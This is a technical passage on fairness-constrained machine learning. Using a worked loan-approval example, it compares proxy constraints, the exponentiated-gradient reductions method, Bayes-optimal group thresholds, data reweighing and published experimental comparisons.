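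The covariance compares the groups' average scores, whereas the gap compares the shares of each group that score above zero. In the loan data, the covariance can shrink greatly without changing the gap. If the lender fits a logistic regression to the credit band alone, with a score of b for the low band and b + w for the high band, the covariance is 0.24 × 0.42 × w, or about 0.10w. Without a constraint, w is 2.9 and the covariance is 0.29. As the lender tightens c, w shrinks, but the model still approves the high band and refuses the low band. The gap therefore stays at 42 points until c reaches about 0.017, 94% below the unconstrained covariance. Below that, the model refuses everyone and the gap drops to zero, so no value of c produces a gap of 10 points.

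A few extreme scores can also satisfy the proxy. Take ten people in each group. Everyone in group 0 scores −1, while in group 1 nine people score +1 and one scores −19. Both groups average −1, so the covariance is zero, but the model approves 90% of group 1 and nobody in group 0. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the mismatch between proxies and true gaps to such points far from the boundary. Lohaus and colleagues add that the covariance ignores the intercept, so adding the same constant to every score changes who gets approved but not the covariance. In their test on 1,000 records from Adult, tightening the limit had no effect on the gap for a flexible model, which can satisfy the proxy by moving a few people's scores.

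A bounded proxy limits the influence of extreme scores. One example is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−αt)), which lies between 0 and 1 and approaches a step as α grows. For such proxies, *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) gives an upper bound of ε + γ on the true gap in the training data when the proxy gap is at most ε and every person's proxy value is within γ of 0 or 1. The correct bound is slightly larger, (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), because the proxy can understate one group's rate while overstating the other's. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the true gap is at most 6.1 percentage points.

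A developer can check the condition on γ only after training, when calculating the true gap is just as easy. Lohaus and colleagues make this objection to an earlier bound for linear proxies, and it applies here too. Still, on Adult and a set of law school records, Khatti and colleagues found that models trained with a steep proxy (α = 50) had almost exactly the statistical rate requested, while those trained with an unscaled sigmoid missed it by a wide margin. The problem is no longer convex, though, so the solver may return a model that is less accurate than the best one within the limit.

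Many developers use a penalty instead of a constraint, adding λ times the squared proxy gap to the loss. Any training software can minimise the sum, but λ sets the trade-off between loss and disparity rather than the size of the gap, so the developer has to train repeatedly to find a value that gives an acceptable gap. On the law school data, Khatti and colleagues found that a heavier penalty did not always make the model fairer.

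Lohaus and colleagues' method, SearchFair, adds a guarantee to this search. They penalise a signed version of the proxy, so increasing λ eventually moves the model from favouring one group to favouring the other. They prove that the true gap changes continuously with λ under technical conditions, including that almost nobody lies exactly on the decision boundary. Some value in between must therefore give a gap of zero, and repeatedly halving the interval finds it, up to sampling error. The guarantee does not cover accuracy. On Adult, SearchFair and the other methods that achieved demographic parity all ended up close to a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction.

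### Adversarial training

Adversarial training needs no formula for the gap. Madras and colleagues used it to learn new features, but a developer can also apply it directly to a classifier by giving the adversary the classifier's score as input. The two models train together. The adversary minimises its error in predicting the group, and the classifier minimises its prediction loss minus a multiple of the adversary's loss.

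The result depends on what the adversary can detect. Suppose it is a logistic regression that receives only the score. Its loss is convex, and the slope of that loss at a weight of zero is proportional to the covariance between score and group. When the covariance is zero, the best weight is therefore zero and the adversary learns nothing, so it cannot detect the difference between groups in the example with nine scores of +1 and one of −19. A neural network would detect it, but then two non-convex models keep adjusting to each other, and training may cycle instead of converging. The developer gets no stated limit on the gap and no bound on the loss of accuracy.

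### Reduction to cost-sensitive learning

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, work with the actual approval rates rather than smooth proxies for the gap. They convert the constrained problem into a series of cost-sensitive problems, which existing software can already solve.

They begin by writing the fairness condition as linear inequalities. For demographic parity there are two for each group a:

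Pr(h(X) = 1 | A = a) − Pr(h(X) = 1) ≤ c,

Pr(h(X) = 1) − Pr(h(X) = 1 | A = a) ≤ c.

Equalized odds takes the same form, with the rates calculated separately for people with favourable and unfavourable labels. The method covers any measure built from averages over fixed sets of people. It does not cover predictive parity, which compares the share of favourable labels among the people the model approves, because the set of approved people changes with the model.

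Agarwal and colleagues also allow randomised classifiers. A randomised classifier Q is a probability distribution over ordinary classifiers, and it draws one of them to make each prediction. Its error and approval rates are weighted averages of its members' rates, so the problem is linear in Q even if the original family H is hard to optimise over.

Each constraint k then gets a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0, and these combine with the error into the Lagrangian

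L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λₖ(γₖ(Q) − cₖ),

where γₖ(Q) is the left-hand side of constraint k. This describes a game between two players. A learner chooses Q to make L small, and an auditor chooses the multipliers to make it large, with their sum limited to B. If Q violates a constraint, the auditor can raise L by putting weight on it, so the learner does best to respect the limits as long as B is large enough. The algorithm, known as exponentiated gradient, looks for a point where neither player can gain much by changing their choice:

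1. Start with θₖ = 0 for every constraint.
2. Set the multipliers to λₖ = B exp(θₖ)/(1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)).
3. Convert the multipliers into costs and train a classifier h that minimises the total cost.
4. Average all the classifiers trained so far, with equal weight, and average the multipliers too. Stop if neither player could improve on these averages by more than a chosen tolerance ν.
5. Otherwise add η(γₖ(h) − cₖ) to each θₖ, where η is the step size, and return to step 2.

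A violated constraint gains weight exponentially in step 5, and a constraint with room to spare loses it.

For demographic parity, the costs in step 3 are simple. Refusing someone costs 1 if their label is favourable and 0 otherwise. Approving someone costs 1 if their label is unfavourable and 0 otherwise, plus an adjustment for their group:

δₐ = λₐ/pₐ − Σ λ_b.

Here pₐ is the group's share of the records, the sum runs over all groups, and λₐ is the multiplier on the group's upper limit minus the multiplier on its lower limit. A group with too few approvals gets a negative adjustment, which lowers the penalty for approving its members. The adjustments, weighted by group size, add up to zero.

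Most software takes labels and weights instead of costs, so the algorithm labels each record with its lower-cost decision and weights it by the difference between the two costs. Each round is then an ordinary weighted training run. The algorithm needs the protected attribute to calculate the costs, but the classifiers can make predictions without it.

### The loan data with a 10-point limit

Suppose the lender wants a gap of at most 10 points and lets the model use the applicant's group. Group 0 makes up 40% of the applicants, so a 10-point gap puts its approval rate 6 points below the overall rate and group 1's rate 4 points above it. The lender therefore sets c = 0.06.

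In the first round all multipliers are equal, so the adjustments cancel and the learner returns the earlier rule of approving the high band. Group 0's approval rate is 25.2 points below the overall rate, which exceeds the limit by 19.2 points. The auditor adds 0.192η to the θ for this constraint, which lowers the penalty for approving members of group 0. The learner keeps returning the same rule until group 0's adjustment passes −0.75. The officers refused 87.5% of group 0's low band and approved 12.5%, so before the adjustment, the average penalty there is 0.75 higher for approving someone than for refusing them. An adjustment of −0.75 cancels this difference.

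The learner then switches to a rule that also approves group 0's entire low band. Group 0's rate is now 18 points above the overall rate, so the constraint is met with 24 points to spare and its θ falls by 0.24η. The auditor's increases and decreases to θ cancel out if the learner plays the original rule five times for every four times it plays the new one, because 5 × 0.192 = 4 × 0.24. The algorithm therefore approaches a lottery between the two rules with these odds.

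| Rule | Probability | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 0 | Gap in points | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the high band | 5/9 | 70% | 28% | 42 | 19.6% |
| Also approve group 0's low band | 4/9 | 70% | 100% | −30 | 41.2% |
| Lottery between the two | | 70% | 60% | 10 | 29.2% |

On average, the lottery approves 128 of the 288 low-band members of group 0. Its approval rates and error match those of the feature repair that moved 128 people to the high band.

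The adjustments at the solution are −0.75 for group 0 and +0.5 for group 1, which satisfy 0.4 × (−0.75) + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0. They correspond to the following training weights.

| Group | Label | Adjusted cost of refusing | Adjusted cost of approving | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Refused | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | Approved | 1 | −0.75 | 1.75 |
| 0 | Refused | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

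With these weights, group 0's low band is exactly tied, because its 36 approvals have a total weight of 63 and so do its 252 refusals. Group 1's high band is nearly tied, with 162 for approval and 144 for refusal. If the officers had approved slightly fewer people in that band, refusing members of group 1 would have narrowed the gap with the least added error.

The result is much worse if the model is not allowed to use group membership. A rule that approves a share u of the high band and a share v of the low band has a gap of 42(u − v) points, so the limit requires u − v to be at most 0.238. The best such rule approves 24% of the high band and nobody in the low band, with an error of 41.2%. Refusing everyone would give an error of 48%.

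This rule approves about 127 of the 1,000 applicants, compared with 532 before. Approval rates fall to 16.7% in group 1 and 6.7% in group 0, so the gap is 10 points but the statistical rate is still 0.40. The constraint has made both groups worse off without changing their relative chances. *Leveling down in computer vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) reports a related effect in image classifiers, where existing fairness methods reduced performance for every group, and most for the groups that had been doing best.

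The lender could instead require a statistical rate of at least 0.8. This constraint is also linear, because it requires group 0's approval rate to be at least 0.8 times group 1's. The best rule without access to the group now approves the whole high band and 58% of the low band. Approval rates rise to 87.5% for group 1 and 70% for group 0, with an error of 38.5% and a gap of 17.5 points. The lender approves 805 of the 1,000 when the ratio is limited, whereas it refuses almost everyone when the difference is limited. A lender with a fixed budget would need to add a constraint on the total number of loans.

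### What the theorem guarantees

Let Q* be the most accurate randomised classifier that meets the limit in the whole population, and let Q̂ be the algorithm's result. With suitable settings for B, ν and η, Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q*) + Õ(n^(−1/2)),

|Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − Pr(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ c + Õ(nₐ^(−1/2)) for every group a.

Here n is the number of training records, nₐ is the number from group a, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The error on new cases is close to the best achievable within the limit. The possible violation shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so the smallest group has the weakest guarantee. Halving a group's possible violation takes about four times as many records from that group, and extra records from group 1 do little to improve the guarantee for group 0. For equalized odds, nₐ becomes the number of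 records with a given group and label, which is only 120 for approved members of group 0.

Stopping the algorithm early adds at most 2ν to the bound on error and (1 + 2ν)/B to the bound on violation. With B = 100, the second term is about 0.01, or one percentage point. A larger B reduces this term, but the worst-case number of rounds grows with B²/ν².

The theorem depends on three assumptions:

1. The cost-sensitive learner finds the cheapest classifier in H in every round. This is easy with the 16 possible rules on group and band, but software for decision trees or neural networks usually finds a good classifier without proving it the best.
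2. The family H has limited complexity. The proof measures this by how well the family can fit random labels, and requires that ability to fall as the sample grows, typically in proportion to n^(−1/2).
3. The training records and future cases are independent draws from the same population.

The theorem's constants are too large to give the lender a useful guarantee. Covering sampling error with 95% confidence requires loosening group 0's 6-point limit by at least 3.7 × (1/√400 + 1/√1,000), or about 30 points. Reducing this allowance to one point would take more than 900,000 applicants. The theorem does establish that the algorithm approaches the right solution as data accumulate, whereas the covariance constraint may not, however much data the lender has.

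### Lotteries and deterministic alternatives

Like the random feature repair, a lottery can treat applicants with identical records differently. A refused applicant may reasonably ask why, and losing a draw is not a reason based on anything they did. If the lender draws again for each application, people can also keep applying until they win.

The lender can prevent repeated attempts by drawing once per person and keeping the result. The more serious objection is that a lottery is arbitrary, but the alternatives are not obviously better. Everyone in group 0's low band has the same record, so any rule that approves only some of them has to choose on grounds unrelated to their credit. A lottery at least gives them equal chances, which satisfies Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness because that definition compares probabilities of outcomes.

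With so few features, requiring a deterministic rule can greatly increase error. Of the 16 deterministic rules based on group and band, only four keep the gap within 10 points. The most accurate of these approves group 1's high band and group 0's low band, so within group 0 it lends only to the applicants the officers thought least creditworthy. Its gap is 2 points and its error is 46.8%, compared with 29.2% for the lottery. If the model cannot use the group, the only deterministic rules within the limit are to approve everyone or refuse everyone.

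Agarwal and colleagues offer grid search for developers who need a single classifier. With two groups, group 0's adjustment determines group 1's, so the developer can train one classifier for each of a range of values and choose the best compromise. On the loan data, grid search would find the two rules in the lottery, with gaps of 42 and −30 points, but no rule with a gap between those values. An exact credit score would help, because each small change in the adjustment would affect only a few people near the threshold.

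Grid search becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. Four groups require a search in three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds. Lotteries are harder to use with large models because the developer has to store every classifier that might be drawn.

### Other methods with guarantees

*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2019) extends the guarantees to measures that the reductions method excludes, such as predictive parity. Under the lender's original rule, the officers had refused 22.9% of the approved members of group 1 and 25.0% of those in group 0. Requiring both shares to lie between fixed limits l and u is a linear condition. For example, the lower limit requires that, in each group, the number of approved people whom the officers had refused be at least l times the number approved. The method solves one such problem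 for each of many narrow ranges between l and u and keeps the best result. Its guarantee depends on how accurately the developer can estimate the probabilities of label and group for each kind of applicant.

*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2019) adapts the game to models trained by gradient descent. The learner follows the slope of a smooth proxy, but the auditor sets the multipliers by measuring the true rates. The proxy therefore guides the search, while the true rates determine whether a model meets the limit. The solution is again a lottery, but it needs at most one more model than there are constraints. In Lohaus and colleagues' tests on six data sets, this was the only method that matched SearchFair for fairness.

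*FairGrad* (2022) likewise updates multipliers during gradient descent and uses them to reweight each group. To allow a tolerance instead of requiring exact fairness, it keeps two multipliers per constraint, one for each direction of the gap.

### Constraints that hold in training and fail on new data

The assumption of limited complexity matters most for large neural networks. A network that fits every training label makes no errors for any group, so it automatically satisfies equalized odds on the training data. The constraint then has nothing to correct, even if the network's error rates differ between groups on new cases.

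In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained an image network on the CelebA photographs, with blond hair as the label and sex as the protected attribute. They used grid search and a tolerance of 1% for equalized odds. The violation was 6.7% on the training images and 20.3% on the test images. Logistic regression on Adult, trained with the exponentiated-gradient method, had a violation of 6.8% in training and 6.7% in testing, so the simpler model did not overfit the constraint. But neither model met the 1% tolerance, even in training.

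Their remedy, FIFA, requires the network to classify training examples by a margin, which is larger for labels and groups with fewer examples. This keeps the decision boundary away from the groups with the least data. On CelebA, the violation on test images fell to 2.8%. That figure is probably optimistic, because Deng and colleagues report the settings that performed best on the test images, and FIFA has more settings to tune than ordinary training. However, the advantage persisted when they retrained the networks 20 times with the chosen settings.

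Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found the same problem on COMPAS. They compared ordinary training of a neural network with training under three fairness penalties. In every case, the disparity between men and women was larger on new data than in training, especially with small samples. Some penalties slightly reduced this gap between training and new data, while others doubled it.

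They also prove a bound on the average increase in the demographic parity gap from training to new data. With the group sizes n₀ and n₁ treated as fixed, its simplest form is

√(n/2) × (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)) × √I,

where I is the mutual information between the trained model and the features and groups in its training data. It measures, in nats, how much the model depends on the particular people in the sample. For the loan data, the bound is about 9.3 points times √I. A learner that chooses among 16 rules can retain at most ln 16 ≈ 2.8 nats, which limits the average increase to about 15 points. A large network can retain far more. For a given total, the bound is smallest when the groups are equal in size, and it does not depend on the labels.

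*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) also concludes that a fairness gap measured in training carries over to the population if the model's adaptation to its sample grows more slowly than the number of records and no group's share of the population shrinks towards zero. Limiting what the predictions reveal about group membership does not guarantee this, because the model can still overfit the features.

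### More than two outcomes

The original reductions method assumes a yes-or-no prediction with one favourable answer. A lender might instead approve a loan, approve it with a guarantor or refuse it, and a school that assigns pupils to subjects may have no favourable class at all. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extend the algorithm to such cases. Their version of demographic parity requires every group to have the same probability of receiving each possible prediction:

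Pr(h(X) = y | A = a) = Pr(h(X) = y) for every group a and every class y.

With two classes, this reduces to the usual definition. Equalized odds requires the same equality among people with each true label. These conditions are still linear, so the game between learner and auditor works as before, but the number of constraints grows quickly. With two groups, going from two outcomes to three raises the number of inequalities from 4 to 12 for demographic parity and from 8 to 36 for equalized odds. Many of these constraints apply to small sets of people, whose rates are hardest to estimate.

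The extension can also enforce several fairness definitions at once. Boubekraoui and colleagues compared it with six other methods on seven multi-class and three binary data sets, and report fairness improvements of up to 92%. The definitions can still conflict, as demographic parity and equalized odds do on the loan data. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees become empty when the definitions contradict each other, so a developer who combines these two has to set tolerances loose enough to leave a useful model.

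## The price in accuracy, and when both routes reach the same model

With the gap limited to 10 points, the lender reached an error of 29.2% both by moving 128 people to a different credit band and by constrained training. No other method could have done better. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) shows that the lowest achievable error for each permitted gap depends on the population and the fairness measure, not on the stage at which the developer intervenes.

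### The lowest error at each gap

A fair Bayes-optimal classifier is the most accurate classifier whose disparity stays within a limit δ. The competition includes every possible rule, randomised ones too, and assumes that the developer knows the true probability of approval for every kind of applicant. Its error, as a function of the limit, is

T(δ) = min error(f) over all classifiers f with |gap(f)| ≤ δ.

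The curve T is the fairness-accuracy frontier. For the lender, it starts at a gap of 42 points and an error of 19.6%. "Error" still means disagreement with the officers' decisions, so if those decisions were prejudiced, some of the added error along the curve is only disagreement with that prejudice.

### A separate threshold for each group

Let η be the probability that the officers would approve an applicant, given the applicant's group and features. Approving the applicant instead of refusing changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2η, so without a fairness limit the most accurate rule approves whenever η exceeds 1/2.

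Now suppose the lender is willing to accept t points of extra error for each point off the gap. Approving a member of group 1 widens the gap, and approving a member of group 0 narrows it. One person counts for more in a smaller group, so the effect is inversely proportional to the group's share of applicants, p₁ or p₀. Zeng and colleagues prove that the optimal rule approves an applicant when η exceeds

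H₁ = 1/2 + t/(2p₁) in group 1, and H₀ = 1/2 − t/(2p₀) in group 0.

They derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests. A test must detect as many real effects as possible while keeping the rate of false alarms within a limit, and a fair classifier must make as few errors as possible while keeping the gap within a limit. In both problems, the solution ranks cases by how much each one improves the result relative to how much of the limit it uses up.

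In the loan data, approving members of group 0's low band narrows the gap with the least added error, 0.3 points for each point off the gap. Refusing members of group 1's high band would add 0.33 points. So t = 0.3, and the thresholds are 0.5 + 0.3/1.2 = 0.75 for group 1 and 0.5 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.125 for group 0. Group 0's low band lies exactly on its threshold, so the lender needs a lottery there. Zeng and colleagues prove that such randomisation is generally necessary when many people share the same features.

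Equal opportunity leads to different thresholds:

H₁ = q₁/(2q₁ − t) and H₀ = q₀/(2q₀ + t),

where q₁ and q₀ are the shares of all applicants who belong to each group and have a favourable label, here 0.36 and 0.12. The lender's true positive rates are 90% and 70%. Approving group 0's low band is now an expensive remedy, because only one in eight of its members counts towards the true positive rate. It costs 0.72 points of error per point off the gap, compared with 0.25 for refusing members of group 1's high band. The most accurate rule therefore refuses about 93 of that band's 420 members and leaves group 0's decisions alone. Both true positive rates are then 70%, with an error of 24.7%. The optimum for demographic parity approves 168 more people, while the optimum for equal opportunity approves 93 fewer.

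Equalized odds needs two multipliers, one for the true positive rate and one for the false positive rate. Some other fairness measures can reverse the ranking within a group. Wilms and Heitz study measures of how much each decision helps or harms the person concerned, and find cases where the best rule approves people who score below a threshold rather than above it. A lender would struggle to justify such a rule to the stronger applicants it refused, even if the rule is optimal by the chosen measure.

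### Why further reductions cost more

Zeng and colleagues prove that the frontier is convex for any disparity measure that is linear in the classifier's approval probabilities, which includes the gaps in approval rates and in true positive rates. Each further point taken off the gap therefore lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. The coin-toss argument given earlier for pre-processors also applies here. The thresholds show why the losses follow this pattern. As t rises, they change the close calls first, which lowers accuracy only a little, and then the clearer cases.

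The lender's own frontier is a straight line because everyone whose decision changes has the same record. Better information would bend it. Suppose the lender can divide group 0's low band into a middle band, where the officers approved 27 of 108 people, and a bottom band, where they approved 9 of 180. Approving the whole middle band narrows the gap by 27 points and adds 0.2 points of error for each point. Approving people from the bottom band would then add 0.36 per point, so the lender makes fewer errors by refusing 90 members of group 1's high band, which adds 0.33 per point and closes the remaining 15 points. The error at parity is 29.9% instead of 32.2%, even though the finer bands don't improve the unconstrained rule.

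In a simulated example for which Zeng and colleagues could calculate the optimum, the best possible accuracy was 75.7% when the equal opportunity gap could be as large as 30 points. Lowering that limit to 20, 10 and 0 points reduced the best possible accuracy to 75.3%, 74.5% and 73.1%, so each step reduced accuracy by more than the one before.

A convex curve can have straight stretches like the lender's. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) proves that a different curve, which plots one group's expected loss against the other's, is strictly convex and so has no straight stretches. The proof assumes that both losses are strictly convex in the model's parameters.

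### When the model cannot use the group

If the model sees only the features x, it has to use the probability that someone with those features belongs to group 1, Pr(A = 1 | x). Zeng and colleagues show that for demographic parity the optimal rule approves when

Pr(Y = 1 | x) > 1/2 + t(Pr(A = 1 | x) − p₁)/(2p₁p₀).

Features that are more common in group 1 than in the population raise the threshold, and features that are less common lower it. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this to several protected attributes, with a correction that weights each group by the probability that the person belongs to it.

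In the loan data, 78.9% of the high band and 38.5% of the low band belong to group 1, so the thresholds are 0.5 + 0.39t for the high band and 0.5 − 0.45t for the low band. As t rises, the high band reaches its threshold first, at t = 0.68. The optimal rule therefore narrows the gap by refusing high-band applicants from both groups, and at parity it refuses everyone. Each one-point reduction in the gap adds 0.68 points of error, more than twice the increase when the model can use group membership.

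The loss of accuracy depends on how much the features reveal about the group. If they identified the group perfectly, the formula would reduce to the two group thresholds and the restriction would not lower accuracy. Wilms and Heitz report a trained model that applied different thresholds to different groups without access to the protected attribute. A ban on using the attribute therefore does not necessarily prevent group-specific standards when the other features reveal a lot about the group, and it can make fairness require a large loss of accuracy when they reveal little.

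### The same weights from both directions

Zeng and colleagues prove that an ordinary learning algorithm will learn these thresholds if the developer changes either the training data or the penalties for errors. The developer therefore doesn't need to set them explicitly in either data repair or constrained training.

The resampling described earlier multiplies the number of approved records in each group by 1 − H and the number of refused records by H, where H is the group's threshold. If the officers approved a share η of some kind of applicant, the ratio of approved to refused records for that kind becomes η(1 − H) to (1 − η)H. Approvals then outnumber refusals exactly when η exceeds H, so a learner that predicts the more common label applies the fair threshold.

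In their cost theorem, the data stay unchanged, and wrongly approving a member of the group has cost H while wrongly refusing one has cost 1 − H. The expected cost is (1 − η)H for approving and η(1 − H) for refusing, so the comparison is the same.

A short calculation shows what the learner minimises in both cases. If the weights are not rescaled separately for each group, then for any classifier at all,

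weighted error = ½ (error + t × gap) + a constant,

where the gap is group 1's approval rate minus group 0's. This is the objective of constrained training with a fixed multiplier. The equation holds for linear models and decision trees as well as for the ideal learner, so whatever model family the developer uses, minimising the weighted error gives the most accurate member of that family at the gap it reaches.

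At t = 0.3, the weights are 0.25 for approved and 0.75 for refused members of group 1, and 0.875 and 0.125 for group 0. The reductions algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues ended with weights of 0.5, 1.5, 1.75 and 0.25, in the same order. These are exactly twice as large, and doubling every weight does not change which model the learner fits. Constrained training by reduction is therefore a series of reweightings, where the gap left by earlier models determines the next set of weights.

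The weights of plain reweighing, which left the lender's rule unchanged, are equivalent to thresholds of 61.9% for group 1 and 31.7% for group 0. Both thresholds have moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as parity requires, and the two shifts correspond to slightly different values of t. Agarwal and colleagues note that their grid search can produce these weights only in its equalized-odds version, although Kamiran and Calders designed them for demographic parity.

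The two theorems differ once a weight turns negative, which happens when t exceeds a group's share of the population. A model that uses the group can treat the negative weight as zero, because the right decision is then the same for everyone in that group, but a model that doesn't use the group cannot. For the lender's band-only rule, t = 0.68 gives negative weights to the approved members of group 1 and the refused members of group 0, and resampling cannot use negative weights. Cost-sensitive learning still can, because Agarwal and colleagues' conversion reverses the label of every record with a negative weight. The learner then trains on data in which the officers appear to have approved everyone in group 0 and refused everyone in group 1.

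### Searching for the right setting

The developer knows the limit on the gap but not the value of t that meets it. Zeng and colleagues prove that the gap never increases as t rises, so the developer can find the value by repeated halving:

1. Train a model with t = 0. If its gap is within the limit, stop.
2. Otherwise, take a range of t that must contain the answer and choose its midpoint.
3. Resample the data or set the costs for that t, train a model and measure its gap.
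4. If the gap is still too large, continue with the upper half of the range. If it has fallen below the target, continue with the lower half.

The search on the loan data starts with a range from 0 to 1 and a target gap of zero. It tries 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, which give gaps of −100, 42, −100 and −30 points. It converges on 0.3, where the lender again needs a lottery between the rules on either side.

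Every step requires training another model. For neural networks, Zeng and colleagues save time by adjusting t during a single training run. When they resample, they add or remove only as many records as the new t requires, because drawing a fresh sample each time made the results less stable.

In a simulation with 10,000 training records and 5,000 test records, resampling and group-specific costs each had an accuracy of 0.722 when no disparity in approval rates was allowed. The theoretical optimum was 0.727. The average gap in approval rates on the test records was 0.013 for both methods. Most of that gap is sampling noise, since even a perfectly fair model would show an average absolute gap of about 0.01 on a test set this size. When a gap of 0.10 was allowed, the accuracies were 0.735 and 0.736, and the optimum was 0.736.

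This test was favourable because the features followed normal distributions for which the optimal rules are linear, so logistic regression could represent them exactly. On real data, with neural networks and a target of zero, the average test gap on Adult was 0.8 points with resampling and 1.7 with costs, and on COMPAS it was 3.0 and 3.4. The theorems describe the whole population, and Zeng and colleagues leave the behaviour on finite samples open. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem does cover finite samples, though with the large constants described earlier.

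Outside a simulation, nobody knows the theoretical optimum. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the frontier from each person's group and their probability of a favourable label. They use one part of the data to estimate the thresholds and the rest to estimate the error and the gap, without training a fair model. They also show that for demographic parity t never needs to exceed the larger group's share, so the lender could have searched only from 0 to 0.6.

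A developer could use such an estimate to see how much accuracy a fair model is losing unnecessarily. However, the estimate depends on accurate probabilities. On Adult these came from a logistic regression, and if a model's probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, the frontier will look better than it is. The bound also requires data on over 860,000 people to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated error at one point of the frontier is within 1 percentage point of the true value.

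### How far the data have to move

Plain reweighing is the least distorting way to make label and group independent. The table compares it with repairs that equalize approval rates in the *predictions* of a model that is allowed to use group membership. Group sizes stay at 600 and 400, and a lottery breaks ties.

| Records reweighted | Approved in data, group 1 | Approved in data, group 0 | KL divergence from original | Gap in predictions | Error |
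|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 0 | 42 | 19.6% |
| Plain reweighing | 48% | 48% | 0.044 | 42 | 19.6% |
| Both groups, t = 0.3 | 33% | 75% | 0.267 | 0 | 32.2% |
| Group 0 only | 60% | 75% | 0.178 | 0 | 32.2% |
| Group 1 only | 31% | 30% | 0.109 | 0 | 33.3% |
| Group 0's low band only | 60% | 57% | 0.091 | 0 | 32.2% |

Zeng and colleagues' factors move the data six times as far as plain reweighing. Much of that movement is unnecessary for this lender. Group 1's bands are already on the correct side of its new threshold, so changing group 0 alone gives the same decisions at 0.178 nats, still four times the distortion of plain reweighing. Changing only group 0's low band, until its approvals and refusals have equal weight, reduces the distance to 0.091 nats. But the developer has to know in advance which decisions need to change, whereas the sampling theorem requires only one number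 per group.

Among the fair repairs, a smaller distance from the original data also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Changing group 1 alone distorts the data less than changing group 0 alone, but it produces more errors because the resulting model reaches parity by rejecting 252 of group 1's high-band applicants.

The repair that changes the data least therefore solves a different problem from the repair that makes predictions fair. In an extreme case, the groups have equal shares of favourable labels but different features. Plain reweighing then gives every example a weight of 1 and leaves the data unchanged, yet the model may still favour one group. In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma and colleagues give such an example and criticise plain reweighing for ignoring the distribution of features. They aim for fairness on the repaired data, whereas Zeng and colleagues'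 sampling theorem aims at fairness in the original population.

If the lender trains a model on credit band alone, all four fair repairs in the table leave its gap at 42 points, because the pooled records still favour approving the high band and refusing the low band. The repairs also depend on the fairness measure. At t = 0.3, the data lead to a rule that approves more of group 0's low band, whereas equal opportunity calls for refusing some of group 1's high band. A data owner who wants to publish training data that lead to fair predictions while losing as little accuracy as possible therefore has to know which measure the users will apply and whether their models will take group as an input.

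## What head-to-head experiments show

With unlimited data, data repair and constrained training can reach the same fairness-accuracy frontier. Developers have finite data and software that may not find the best model, so they need experiments to show which approach gets closer in practice. Researchers have compared the two experimentally since at least 2018. Their results conflict, largely because they often tested the methods under unequal conditions.

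### Early comparisons

In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues tested their exponentiated-gradient method against Kamiran and Calders' reweighing and relabelling, with demographic parity as the goal. They used four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, 20,649 records of US law students (to predict who would pass the bar exam) and 60,420 Dutch census records (to predict who had a prestigious occupation). The learners were logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Every method received group membership as a feature.

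No other method tested made fewer errors than reweighing at the same disparity, but reweighing often left a substantial disparity. Relabelling frequently made more errors than another method did at the same disparity. Constrained training generally matched or beat both, and it could be set to any disparity limit, whereas reweighing and relabelling each produced a single result. Except on the Dutch data, almost all the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy.

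Similarly, no rule makes fewer errors than the lender's rule after reweighing, but its gap is still 42 points. The 2018 result is therefore evidence against one fixed set of weights rather than against data repair in general, since Zeng and colleagues later made the weights adjustable.

In 2019, Friedler and colleagues compared variations of four methods, none of them post-processing. In *Through the Data Management Lens* (2022), Islam, Fariha and colleagues compared 18 variants of 13 methods from all three stages. They tested them on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets, combining the repairs and post-processing methods with logistic regression. They found no significant difference in performance between data repair and constrained training, while post-processing was 2–5% less accurate on average.

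The results of data repair depended on the learner, so the researchers did not conclude that it always keeps up with constrained training. When they combined the repairs with four other kinds of model on the Adult dataset, both accuracy and fairness varied considerably. They suggest tuning each model for the repaired data.

The two routes also differed in their fairness measures, since several of the constrained methods aimed at equalized odds and none of the repairs did. On Adult, ordinary logistic regression already had similar error rates for men and women but very different rates of favourable predictions, so methods that aimed at demographic parity had more to correct and lost more accuracy. Comparing the averages of the two routes would therefore partly compare the two fairness measures.

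Islam and colleagues also measured running time. Reweighing and Feldman and colleagues' rank repair were about as fast as post-processing, while Calmon and colleagues' method slowed sharply as the number of features grew. Constrained methods were less affected by the number of features but slowed as the number of records grew.

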